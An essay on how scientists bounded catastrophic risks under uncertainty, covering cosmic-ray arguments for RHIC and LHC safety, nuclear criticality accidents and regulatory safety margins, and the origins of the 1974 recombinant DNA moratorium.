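Physicists can sometimes check a safety argument without relying on the theory behind it, by seeing whether the same event has already happened many times without harm. They tried this for two particle colliders, which accelerate particles in opposite directions to nearly the speed of light and smash them together.

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. That July the physicist Frank Wilczek discussed in *Scientific American* whether it could produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. Wilczek thought a disaster was "not plausible", but newspapers reported the possibility, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists for a report. One of them was Wilczek,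 whom Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, calls "the inadvertent rabble-rouser". By the end of September they had concluded that there was no reason for delay.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the committee's paper by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, considers three ways the collider might destroy the Earth. It might make a black hole. If empty space is not already in its lowest-energy state, a collision might set off a change that would spread at the speed of light and alter everything it reached. Or the collider might make a dangerous strangelet, a small lump of strange matter. For that to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last, and a collision of gold nuclei would have to be able to produce one with a negative charge. A negative strangelet would attract and absorb other nuclei, where a positive one would repel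 them, and might grow until it had converted the planet.

Jaffe and colleagues had theoretical reasons to reject all three, but such reasons can quickly become outdated. Wilczek had also explained in print why colliders could not make black holes, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind his explanation.

Physicists could check the risk against observations of cosmic rays, which are particles from space, mostly atomic nuclei. Some carry far more energy than any accelerator can supply, and cosmic rays have been hitting planets, stars and one another for billions of years. Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this in 1983 to study the danger to the vacuum. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth by now. RHIC would produce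 about 2 × 10¹¹ in its lifetime. If none of the 10⁴⁷ had destroyed the vacuum, the chance that RHIC would do so was no more than about 2 in 10³⁶.

The argument looks just as strong for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine that CERN, the European physics laboratory, was preparing in 2008. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of its two main detectors. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least equivalent energy have struck the Earth since it formed. Those collisions are equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes, and cosmic-ray collisions across the visible universe are equivalent to about 10³¹ programmes.

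### Fast products and slow ones

This reasoning has a gap because colliders and cosmic rays can leave new objects moving at very different speeds. Colliders crash particles head-on, so a new object might come out almost at rest and settle into the Earth, just as the wreckage stays in place when two cars of equal weight and speed crash head-on. A cosmic ray usually hits a stationary atom, and whatever it creates flies off at close to the speed of light, like wreckage sliding down the road after a car hits a parked one.

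Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) explained in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that a strangelet moving faster than about a tenth of the speed of light would probably break apart when it hit a nucleus. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and cosmic rays have been hitting it for billions of years. But if those collisions made only fast strangelets, the Moon might have survived because the strangelets shattered before they could stop.

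Dar and colleagues therefore considered head-on collisions in space, which happen occasionally when two cosmic rays of similar energy meet while travelling in opposite directions. Any slow strangelet from such a collision would drift in the surrounding gas until the gas collapsed into a star, and would then consume the star in something like a supernova. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From this rate, the three physicists calculated that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 1 in 10¹⁹ per RHIC collision, or about 2 in 100 million over ten years of running.

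This bound also has a gap. A strangelet that decayed after, say, a thousandth of a second would never reach a star, but it might last long enough to do damage in a laboratory. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, listed several such gaps, some of them new, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000). Jaffe and colleagues were not very worried by them. They pointed out that the assumptions used to get around the bounds would not make dangerous strangelets any likelier, and that no bound can hold if a critic may assume arbitrarily bad physics. They based their case mainly on theory and treated the cosmic-ray evidence as additional support.

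### How dense stars repaired the argument

By 2008 the main worry had moved to black holes. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity becomes strong enough at very short distances that the LHC could make tiny ones. Physicists expected these to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, but no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect it directly. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong and the black holes lasted.

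The risk from electrically charged black holes is easier to assess because physicists have thoroughly measured how matter slows charged particles. The Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about half the greatest mass the LHC could produce, and the Sun would stop the heavier ones. If such black holes exist, the Earth and Sun have been collecting them for billions of years and have survived. A neutral black hole would interact only through its gravity. One made by a cosmic ray would hit something about once on its way through the Earth and continue into space, and the Sun could not stop it either, but a slow one made at the LHC might stay in the Earth.

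Giddings and Mangano considered stars dense enough to stop even these black holes. A white dwarf, the remnant of a star like the Sun, packs roughly the Sun's mass into a ball the size of the Earth. Cosmic rays hitting a white dwarf would make black holes, the star would trap them, and they would grow.

How fast the black holes grew would depend on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong short-range form to the familiar one. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom), a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth was consumed. If the distance is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes would have consumed white dwarfs long ago. Any distance large enough to endanger the Earth would therefore also have led to the destruction of white dwarfs.

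Several known white dwarfs meet the requirements, including a magnetic field weak enough to let the cosmic rays in. One is about 2.5 billion years old, but in the most dangerous versions of the theory it could not have lasted more than a few thousand years. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide a further check. Where the two physicists were unsure of a value, they chose the one least favourable to safety, assuming the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

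Ord and colleagues praised the safety case for giving a series of arguments, each of which applies if the one before it fails. The black holes should evaporate. If they do not, they should keep a charge, and then the Earth or the Sun would have stopped them. If they are both stable and neutral, the stars show that they are harmless. Ord and colleagues still did not want the safety report to settle the question. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low.

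Michelangelo Mangano went much further in a talk at Oxford, speaking of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That may be a fair estimate if the physics is right, but it cannot be the whole risk, because nobody's reasoning is that reliable. Mangano was one of the five members of the group that CERN asked to review the LHC's safety, and four of the five worked in CERN's theory division. Their closeness to the project does not change the ages of the white dwarfs used as evidence, but it is a reason to want outsiders to check the reasoning that leads from those ages to the conclusion that the collider is safe.

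### What survivors can learn

Hut and Rees's argument from 10⁴⁷ collisions also faces the problem that some disasters leave nobody to report them. A vacuum collapse is an extreme case, because it would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could observe one from a distance. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) wrote in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival doesn't rule out such events sterilising a typical region of space every 10,000 years, because our region might have been extraordinarily lucky.

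Tegmark and Bostrom got round this problem by using the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Let τ be the average time between catastrophes in a given place. The chance that a region is still intact at time *t* is e^(−t/τ), so if τ is short, nearly all observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. By comparing its age with estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is at least 1.1 billion years. They combined this with the Brookhaven report's finding that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, and put the annual risk from accelerators at no more than 1 in 10¹².

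In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent objects that the calculation counts catastrophes from before a planet existed as though they would have prevented it from forming. A strangelet that passed through a cloud of gas billions of years before the Sun formed would not have prevented the planets from forming later. The objection seems right for strangelets and black holes, but it is weaker for vacuum collapse, which would permanently ruin a region whenever it happened. Kent also disputes the factor of 1,000, which falls to 10 on cautious assumptions.

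For strangelets and black holes, Tegmark and Bostrom also mention a simpler remedy, which is to look at objects whose destruction astronomers would have survived. Mercury and Neptune have not turned into strange matter, and people on Earth could have observed it if they had. The white dwarfs pass the same test. RHIC had been running for five years before anyone corrected this flaw in its safety case.

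### How small is small enough?

A valid bound can still be too weak. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent considers a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone. With a world population of about 6 billion at the time, that equals 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that any government would have let RHIC open if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and argues that a risk-averse society should consider the small chance of losing everyone at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

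Dar and colleagues wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but a risk as high as their bound allowed would make the Earth's destruction likely within that time. The first version of the Brookhaven report said that even a bound of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, the committee removed the phrase, tightened its figures and said that it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. By then the US government had authorised the experiment, and Kent understood that it did so partly because of the first version. Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to that version in 2003.

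For comparison, Kent used British rules on nuclear waste, which require operators to keep reducing the risk of an accident until it is below one in a million a year. Such an accident would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaling that limit to the whole population gives about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, and counting the future generations who would never live lowers it to 1 in 10²². The table converts the main figures to ten years of running.

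| Figure | Chance of disaster in ten years | Expected deaths at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 10¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Tegmark and Bostrom | 1 in 10¹¹ | 0.06 |
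| Kent's limit, present population only | 1 in 10¹⁴ | 0.00006 |

Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the 500-million-year claim, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the number of people alive. The objection has some merit, because a bound is an upper limit and the real risk may well be zero. Kent agrees that it may be zero, but says that anyone who relies on the bound alone must be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the bound allows. Anyone who would not go ahead at that level of risk is also relying on theory, and should say so.

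Others suggested that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, which is about one in a billion a year. Kent answers that a factory could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that everybody dies of something. A better reply is that research brings benefits, perhaps including discoveries that save many lives. Kent accepts this as a possible reason to take a risk, but not as a reason to call it negligible. The limit of 1 in 10²² is the least persuasive part of the case because it depends on a guess about a billion years of human history. The proposal to agree on a limit before the experiment, with advice from experts who have no stake in it, does not depend on any of these numbers.

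### Which bounds hold up

A second argument helps only if it can still be right when the first is wrong. The strangelet bounds fall short because they were supposed to replace theory but, as Kent notes, still need it to settle how collisions would make strangelets, how fast these would move and how long they would last. The white dwarf argument does better because it starts by supposing that Hawking was mistaken. It then depends mainly on the measured ages of stars and on how matter falls towards a small heavy object, which physicists can work out without knowing what goes on inside the object.

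There also have to be enough natural collisions that match the planned ones. About 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have occurred on the Moon's surface at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator. But RHIC uses gold at higher energies, and gold and similarly heavy nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Counting only exact matches therefore leaves far fewer trials and a much weaker bound on the risk. Physicists also have to repeat the analysis for more powerful machines, as Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy of the LHC.

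The designers of Castle Bravo could not use observations of stars to check how their lithium would behave, and AI developers have no obvious equivalent check for their systems either.

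## How does nuclear safety keep a margin when the danger point is uncertain?

People who handle uranium and plutonium can check their calculations by causing a controlled version of the event they want to prevent. They add material to an assembly until a chain reaction just sustains itself, record how much it took, and take the assembly apart. Laboratories have done this thousands of times since 1942, and engineers use the results to decide how far every tank and storage rack must stay from the danger point. The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition and colliders could not check their calculations this way.

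When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three neutrons. Some escape from the material, and others are absorbed without causing fission. The effective multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.9, 1,000 fissions cause 900 more, which cause 810, and the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, the reaction sustains itself and engineers call the material critical, and if k is above 1, the reaction grows.

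The value of k depends on more than the amount of material. Neutrons escape more easily from a thin slab than from a ball of the same weight. Water slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. A layer of metal around the material, or a person standing next to it, reflects some of the escaping neutrons back in.

### Why operators have time to react

Nearly all the neutrons from a fission come out at once. In uranium-235, about 0.65% come out an average of about 13 seconds later, when some of the fission fragments decay. Without these delayed neutrons, nobody could control a reactor by moving rods in and out.

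In a reactor made largely of graphite, a neutron typically lasts about a thousandth of a second before a nucleus absorbs it. If every neutron were prompt, a reactor with a k of 1.0006 would double its power in little more than a second. The few delayed neutrons lengthen the average time between generations to nearly a tenth of a second, so doubling takes more than a minute.

That holds only while the reaction needs the delayed neutrons to keep going. Prompt neutrons make up 99.35% of the total, so they can sustain the reaction alone once

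k × (1 − 0.0065) = 1, which gives k ≈ 1.0065

A chain reaction is prompt critical when prompt neutrons alone can sustain it. According to a wartime Los Alamos report, *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, the number of neutrons doubles in minutes or perhaps seconds when the reaction is slightly above critical, but in a small fraction of a second once it is prompt critical. In a solid lump of metal, where neutrons last about a hundred-millionth of a second, the doubling time can be a few millionths of a second. A reactor operator therefore works in the band between critical and prompt critical, which is less than 1% wide, and about 0.2% wide for plutonium.

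### Chicago Pile-1

Enrico Fermi and his group first entered that band on 2 December 1942, in a squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. Their reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of graphite bricks containing lumps of uranium and uranium oxide. They had already built 30 smaller piles that could not reach criticality, according to the US Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). They built this one a layer at a time.

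A pile below critical still multiplies the few neutrons that uranium gives off by itself. Each one leads to k more, then k², and so on, and the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

At k = 0.9 the pile turns one neutron into 10, and at k = 0.99 into 100. On a graph of the neutron count against the number of layers, the curve gets steeper and steeper, and it is hard to tell at which layer the count will grow without limit. The inverse of the count is easier to use, because it falls towards zero as k approaches 1. The group could extend that line to zero to predict the layer at which the pile would become critical.

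Every night Fermi's group left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They divided the square of the pile's radius by this reading, because the reading would grow with the square of the radius even if the materials could only just sustain a reaction in an infinitely large pile. Herbert Anderson, who ran the night shift, recalled in an interview for the Nuclear Museum that they knew in advance which layer would make the pile critical (the 51st, as he remembered). He had promised Fermi that he would stop there and go home. During construction, strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the pile below critical. A single strip was enough, and the group took the strips out once a day to check their progress.

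These measurements turned out to be a much better guide than the original design. Smyth reports in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb project, that the pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. Calculations from the smaller piles had underestimated how well the materials multiplied neutrons. The designers had planned a generous size because they were unsure the pile would work at all, but the extra size made it less safe. A crew that built the full design without taking measurements would have passed the critical size without knowing it.

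On the day of the start-up, George Weil pulled out the last control rod in steps, mostly of a foot or less. After each step Fermi worked out where on the chart the neutron count would level off, and each time he was right. A count that levels off means that k is still below 1. If it had settled somewhere unexpected, Fermi would have learned while the pile was still safe that he had misunderstood something. The start-up, which some people now cite as a model for AI developers, depended on the group being able to measure their approach all the way up, and on the measured quantity changing smoothly.

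They also prepared for the prediction to be wrong. A motor-driven rod would drop in automatically if the count rose too high. Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope that held up a weighted emergency rod, and three men on a platform were ready to flood the pile with a cadmium solution. The automatic rod slammed in once, shortly before lunch, because its trip point was set too low.

Weil pulled his rod out another foot, and Fermi told Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, that the count would now climb without levelling off. The group watched it grow for 28 minutes, counting from 3:25 p.m., before Fermi ordered the emergency rod in at 3:53. The Department of Energy notes that the accepted starting time is now 3:36, which would make it 17 minutes. The pile produced half a watt at most. Ten days later the group ran it at 200 watts and went no higher, because of the radiation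 reaching people in and around the building. With every absorber out, k was about 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical. Smyth adds that the intensity took about four hours to double with a rod one centimetre beyond its critical position.

The experiment took place in the middle of Chicago because the building intended for the pile, in woods outside the city, was not ready. Compton wrote in his memoir that under the university's rules he should have asked its president, Robert Hutchins, for permission. He did not, because Hutchins could not judge the physics and would have had to refuse, which Compton thought would have been wrong. The people of the neighbourhood had no say either. Compton was right about the pile, but someone who had made a mistake in the physics would have found his reason for not asking just as convincing.

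### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Bomb designers needed to know what happens beyond prompt critical, where Fermi had been careful not to go. In early 1945 the physicist Otto Frisch built a machine at Los Alamos that dropped a slug of uranium compound through a hole in a larger assembly. For about a thousandth of a second, as the slug fell through, prompt neutrons alone sustained the reaction. Richard Feynman compared this to tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon, and the machine became known as the Dragon. Gravity was supposed to end each experiment by pulling the slug out of the assembly. *Criticality Safety*, Malenfant's talk on the laboratory's early accidents, describes two occasions when the slug heated up, swelled and stuck in the hole, though nobody suffered lasting harm.

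Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, who had both worked on the Dragon, later died in experiments done by hand. Both used the same 6.2-kilogram plutonium core, which was below critical on its own. Each was surrounding it with neutron-reflecting material to find out how much would make it critical.

On the night of 21 August 1945, Daghlian was stacking 4.4-kilogram bricks of tungsten carbide around the core. He was holding the last one over the stack when the neutron counters showed that adding it would take the assembly past critical. As he pulled his hand back, the brick slipped and landed in the middle, and the core went past prompt critical. He pushed the brick off and took the stack apart, but he had received about 510 rem of radiation and died the following month. A guard in the building received about 50 rem. Daghlian had come back alone to finish an experiment from earlier in the day.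 Historians usually say that this broke a laboratory rule against working alone.

On 21 May 1946, Slotin was showing colleagues how to do a similar experiment with two beryllium shells. He held the upper shell with his thumb through a hole in the top. One edge rested on the lower shell, and he propped up the opposite edge with the tip of a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The seven other people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem, according to *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000).

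Popular accounts say that Slotin ignored the normal practice of using spacers to keep the shells from closing. But Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who was in the room, wrote in a memo a week after the accident (reproduced by Malenfant) that Slotin had put in wedges to stop the shell from dropping, that the wedges failed, and that the existing rules "were nominally complied with". Slotin was still alive at the time, so Schreiber may have been reluctant to blame him. In both versions, a screwdriver was holding the core below critical. Schreiber did criticize the haste, the lack of a rehearsal without plutonium, and the number of people in the room.

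He doubted that new rules would help much. He wanted several people to review each plan, any one of whom could veto it, and observers whose job was to stop anything that looked dangerous. He also thought that anyone no longer nervous about the work should change jobs. No safety device he had seen at Los Alamos could have reacted fast enough to prevent the accident, so he recommended remote control wherever possible. But he warned that a remotely operated assembly might have exploded without a fast shutdown mechanism, a role he said Slotin had filled in this accident.

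Los Alamos put a quarter of a mile of open ground between its experiments and their operators, and other laboratories used shielded cells. The physicist Hugh Paxton, in a history reprinted in Schlesser's training course *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, attributes the earlier hand methods to wartime urgency. Accidents still happened, but people usually survived them. In April 1952, Los Alamos staff remotely brought together 92 kilograms of enriched uranium in 11 plates and caused a burst of 1.5 × 10¹⁶ fissions, about 1.5 times as many as in Daghlian's accident. Nobody received a significant dose. Two people had independently miscalculated the safe number of plates. The regulations required them to draw the kind of graph Fermi's group had used, which would have shown that 11 was too many, but nobody had drawn it.

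### Accidents in factories

Experimenters approach criticality on purpose and usually understand the physics. In plants that make nuclear fuel or bomb parts, nobody intends to come near it, and workers may stand within arm's reach of the material. McLaughlin and colleagues describe 60 criticality accidents up to 1999, 38 in experiments or research reactors and 22 in plants. The plant accidents killed nine people, and three of the survivors lost limbs.

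Of those 22 accidents, 21 involved liquids or slurries. Water lowers the amount of uranium or plutonium needed for a chain reaction, and liquids leak or end up in the wrong vessel. At the Mayak plant in the Soviet Union in March 1953, each vessel of solution was limited to 500 grams of plutonium. Operators moved 624 grams into a vessel logged as empty, so they were over the limit by their own figures. The vessel already held another 224 grams that nobody had recorded. When an operator disconnected the hose, the solution foamed and grew hot.

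McLaughlin and colleagues found no accident that they could attribute to an analyst's faulty calculation, and none that revealed new physics. Equipment failure was never the sole cause. Every accident had several causes, the most important being human actions, and they assign part of the responsibility to supervisors, senior managers and regulators. This is good evidence that the calculations are reliable, but it is limited because plants in the 1950s often ran with little expert analysis. A sound limit also gives no protection if operators exceed it.

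Around 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union each had about one plant accident a year. Of the 22 reported plant accidents, 16 happened by the end of 1965 and the other six over the next 34 years. The last in the United States was in 1978, and the last reported anywhere was in 1999, according to the NCSD Education Committee's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a white paper from the American Nuclear Society.

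Part of the improvement came from changing the shape of the vessels. In a tall, narrow tank, so many neutrons escape through the sides that even a concentrated solution stays below critical. Soviet plants had started with wide vessels to maximise production, and by 1968 they had replaced more than 95% of them. Managers also hired criticality specialists, and experimenters began to publish their data and write standards. These changes cost money and reduced output, and most of them came after people had died.

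### Allowing for errors nobody has found

Engineers now estimate k with computer programs that follow simulated neutrons through a model of the tank or rack. They can't just require the answer to be below 1, because the program may be wrong. So they first test it on laboratory experiments that were critical, where the true k is known to be 1. If the program gives an average of 0.995, it has a bias of −0.005, so it makes material look slightly safer than it is. They then estimate the uncertainty in the bias, usually making it large enough that they can be 95% confident it covers 95% of similar cases.

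The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods*, which the US regulator published in April 2025, gives the resulting limit as

upper limit = 1 + bias − uncertainty in the bias − margin for known gaps − margin for unknown errors

The numbers below are invented but realistic.

| Step | Change | Limit so far |
|---|---|---|
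| Critical point | | 1.000 |
| Bias of the program | −0.005 | 0.995 |
| Uncertainty in the bias | −0.010 | 0.985 |
| Known gap, such as a material missing from the experiments | −0.005 | 0.980 |
| Errors nobody has identified | −0.050 | 0.930 |

An engineer could approve a tank with a calculated k of 0.92 but not one at 0.94, although the best estimate for the second tank, after correcting for the bias, is only 0.945. If the program instead makes material look more dangerous than it is, engineers do not correct for the bias, because they do not want to raise a limit based on an error they cannot explain.

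The total distance below 1, here 0.07, is the margin of subcriticality. More than two-thirds of it is for errors that nobody has identified. Ord and colleagues worried that a safety report might leave out the chance of a flaw in its own reasoning, and this last subtraction is a practical way to allow for one, though it does not come with a probability. In its draft guidance, *Notice of Availability of Draft Interim Staff Guidance Document* (2006), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts that there is some low likelihood that material calculated to be below critical is actually critical, and that in general nobody can quantify that likelihood.

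The usual size of this last margin, 0.05, comes from custom and judgement, and one industry name for it is "arbitrary margin". The 2006 draft sets 0.02 as the minimum under the best conditions, because physicists generally know the relevant cross sections to no better than 1 or 2%, and programming errors discovered over the years have shifted k by about the same amount. Plants need a larger margin if the experiments do not closely resemble their own conditions, and may argue for a smaller one if the match is nearly exact, as it can be for finished fuel assemblies.

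Some companies tried to justify a smaller margin by comparing two statistical methods. The commission told its reviewers not to accept this, because there could be errors that neither method accounts for. It also noted that companies had become more interested in cutting the margin, since the margin limits how much they can store and process. Better computers were also letting them replace pessimistic models with realistic ones. Each change can be reasonable by itself, but a plant that makes both reduces its protection twice, so the commission asks for a stronger technical case as the margin shrinks.

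### Two things must go wrong

A low k does not always mean that a tank is safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of a container of dry uranium oxide powder, which may be far below critical until somebody adds water. Natural uranium in ordinary water can have a k close to 1, but it can never go above 1. The margin of subcriticality covers mistakes in calculating k, but plants need other protection against changes in the material or its surroundings.

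Under the double contingency principle, designers should arrange a process so that a criticality accident would take at least two unlikely and independent changes at the same time. For instance, a flooded store should stay below critical if the containers are in their proper places, and misplaced containers should stay below critical if the store is dry. Designers do not have to show that the store would stay below critical if both happened at once. Independence is therefore very important, because two safeguards that fail for the same reason are worth little more than one.

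The 1999 accident at JCO's fuel plant in Tokai-mura, Japan, shows how a safety margin can be lost. Three workers were preparing a uranium solution under a limit of 2.4 kilograms of uranium per batch, and the plant's licence required them to store it in narrow columns. But the tap under the columns was only about 10 centimetres above the floor, so filling the product containers from it was awkward. The workers instead poured one batch after another into a wide mixing tank, and the radiation alarms sounded towards the end of the seventh. The same 45 litres of solution would have been far below critical in the columns.

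The decision to use the wide tank removed two protections that had looked separate, the batch limit and the narrow columns. The reaction continued for about 20 hours, until teams drained the water that surrounded the tank and reflected neutrons back into it. Two of the workers died. The licence had described a criticality accident as not credible. McLaughlin and colleagues think this belief helped cause the accident, because neither the company nor the licensing officials had properly reviewed the procedures and equipment.

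### Beyond the experiments

The bias is useful only if the experiments resemble the plant, so analysts look for experiments with the same fissile material, the same absorbers and neutrons of similar energy. When a plant's conditions fall outside the range of the experiments, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises analysts to look for more experiments first. If there are none, they may extend the trend in the bias by less than 10%. They have to allow for more uncertainty the further they extend it, and they can change the material in the model in small steps to check that k varies smoothly. The commission warns them not to treat the extension as pure mathematics, because the data that matter outside the tested range may be less accurate than those inside it.

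A case can also seem to be inside the range when it is not. The 2025 report describes a solution of highly enriched uranium in heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen. Its typical neutron energy lay between those of two large groups of experiments, one with uranium in ordinary water and one with uranium metal. A trend line through both groups predicted a bias of about −0.002, but the true bias was about −0.013. An analyst who trusted the line would have overestimated the safety of the solution by about 0.01, half the minimum margin for unknown errors. None of the experiments on the line had used heavy water, but on a graph the prediction would have looked like ordinary interpolation.

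Sometimes a plant contains a material that no suitable experiment includes. Adding two or three loosely related experiments to a set of a hundred does not solve this, because their effect disappears in the average. If the material absorbs neutrons, the analyst can leave it out of the model and check whether k is still below the limit. The analyst can also exaggerate the possible error. Physicists know the cross section of boron-10, a common absorber, to within about 2%, so an analyst might calculate how much k changes if the amount of boron is off by 10%, and subtract that change from the limit. The report calls this factor of five "purely arbitrary" and says its merit is that it is easy to defend. If nothing else works, the analyst can propose a margin large enough to cover the material's whole effect, but then has to persuade the reviewers and the regulator to accept it.

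Spent reactor fuel is a long-standing example of an uncertain danger point. It contains plutonium and dozens of fission products that were not in the fresh fuel, and some of these fission products absorb neutrons. In the 1980s French researchers ran 156 experiments with rods that matched the uranium and plutonium in typical spent fuel but contained no fission products. Anyone who wants to count on those absorbers to pack more fuel into a storage facility still has to estimate the error in calculating their effect from nuclear data instead of measuring it.

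Even this gap is small compared with those in the earlier cases. Analysts know which materials are missing and can estimate from theory how much each one could change k. They also have results from thousands of experiments in which researchers reached the danger point and recorded exactly where it was. Those experiments were possible because going slightly past critical, under control or behind enough shielding, normally does little harm.

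## Why did biologists halt recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and why did they resume?

Biologists who began joining DNA from different species in the early 1970s could not approach the danger in small steps as Fermi had. An escaped bacterium may multiply, and nobody had tested whether a bacterium with foreign genes would spread or make people ill.

The technique starts with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular sequences. Researchers use it to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their main chromosome. They insert foreign DNA into the gap and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies, or clones, the new DNA each time it divides. The bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), because geneticists knew it best. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and can swap plasmids with the bacteria around them, some of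 which cause disease.

### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, worked with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Several million people had already received the virus in contaminated batches of early polio vaccine, which manufacturers grew in monkey kidney cells. The available records showed no change in their cancer rates, but nobody had done a thorough study. Berg wanted to use SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40's genes into *E. coli*, so that the bacteria would make copies for her to study.

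Mertz described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object to putting genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that grows in the human gut. Fredrickson, who issued the official rules as director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes the call in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Mertz dropped the project. She was also uneasy about where genetic engineering might lead, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). Berg saw no real danger at first, but after consulting colleagues he decided that winter to keep SV40 out of bacteria.

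In 1972 Mertz and her colleague Ronald Davis found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves matching "sticky" ends on any DNA it cuts, so pieces from different sources join easily. She used it to make plasmids containing SV40, then destroyed them in a steam steriliser without testing whether *E. coli* would copy them.

In January 1973, Berg and others met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss the hazards of tumour viruses. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be justified by the lives that cancer research would save. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the people who died might easily have no connection with the work. Berg then had his laboratory staff tested, and all of them had antibodies to SV40. None was ill, but the people who handled the virus had evidently been exposed to it.

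Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, at first kept to bacterial genes. In March 1973 they used EcoRI to join two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and *E. coli* copied the combined plasmid. When Boyer announced this at a conference in June, the participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. By October John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had cloned frog DNA in *E. coli* with Cohen and Boyer, without telling Berg beforehand.

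Researchers soon asked for the plasmids. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some were planning the same kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. When Berg asked callers about the risks, he found that they had not considered them at all, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

### What the Berg letter asked for

The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues in April 1974. They decided to ask everyone to stop the experiments that worried them most. Eleven scientists, including Watson, Cohen and Boyer, signed the resulting letter, which *Science* published on 26 July. In it Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

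- Type 1 was making plasmids that might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where the strain did not already have it. This type also included plasmids with new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics.
- Type 2 was linking DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They asked researchers to weigh carefully, but not to halt, experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, as Morrow had done with frog DNA, because many animal cells contain sequences also found in some tumour viruses. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since there were few data on the hazards.

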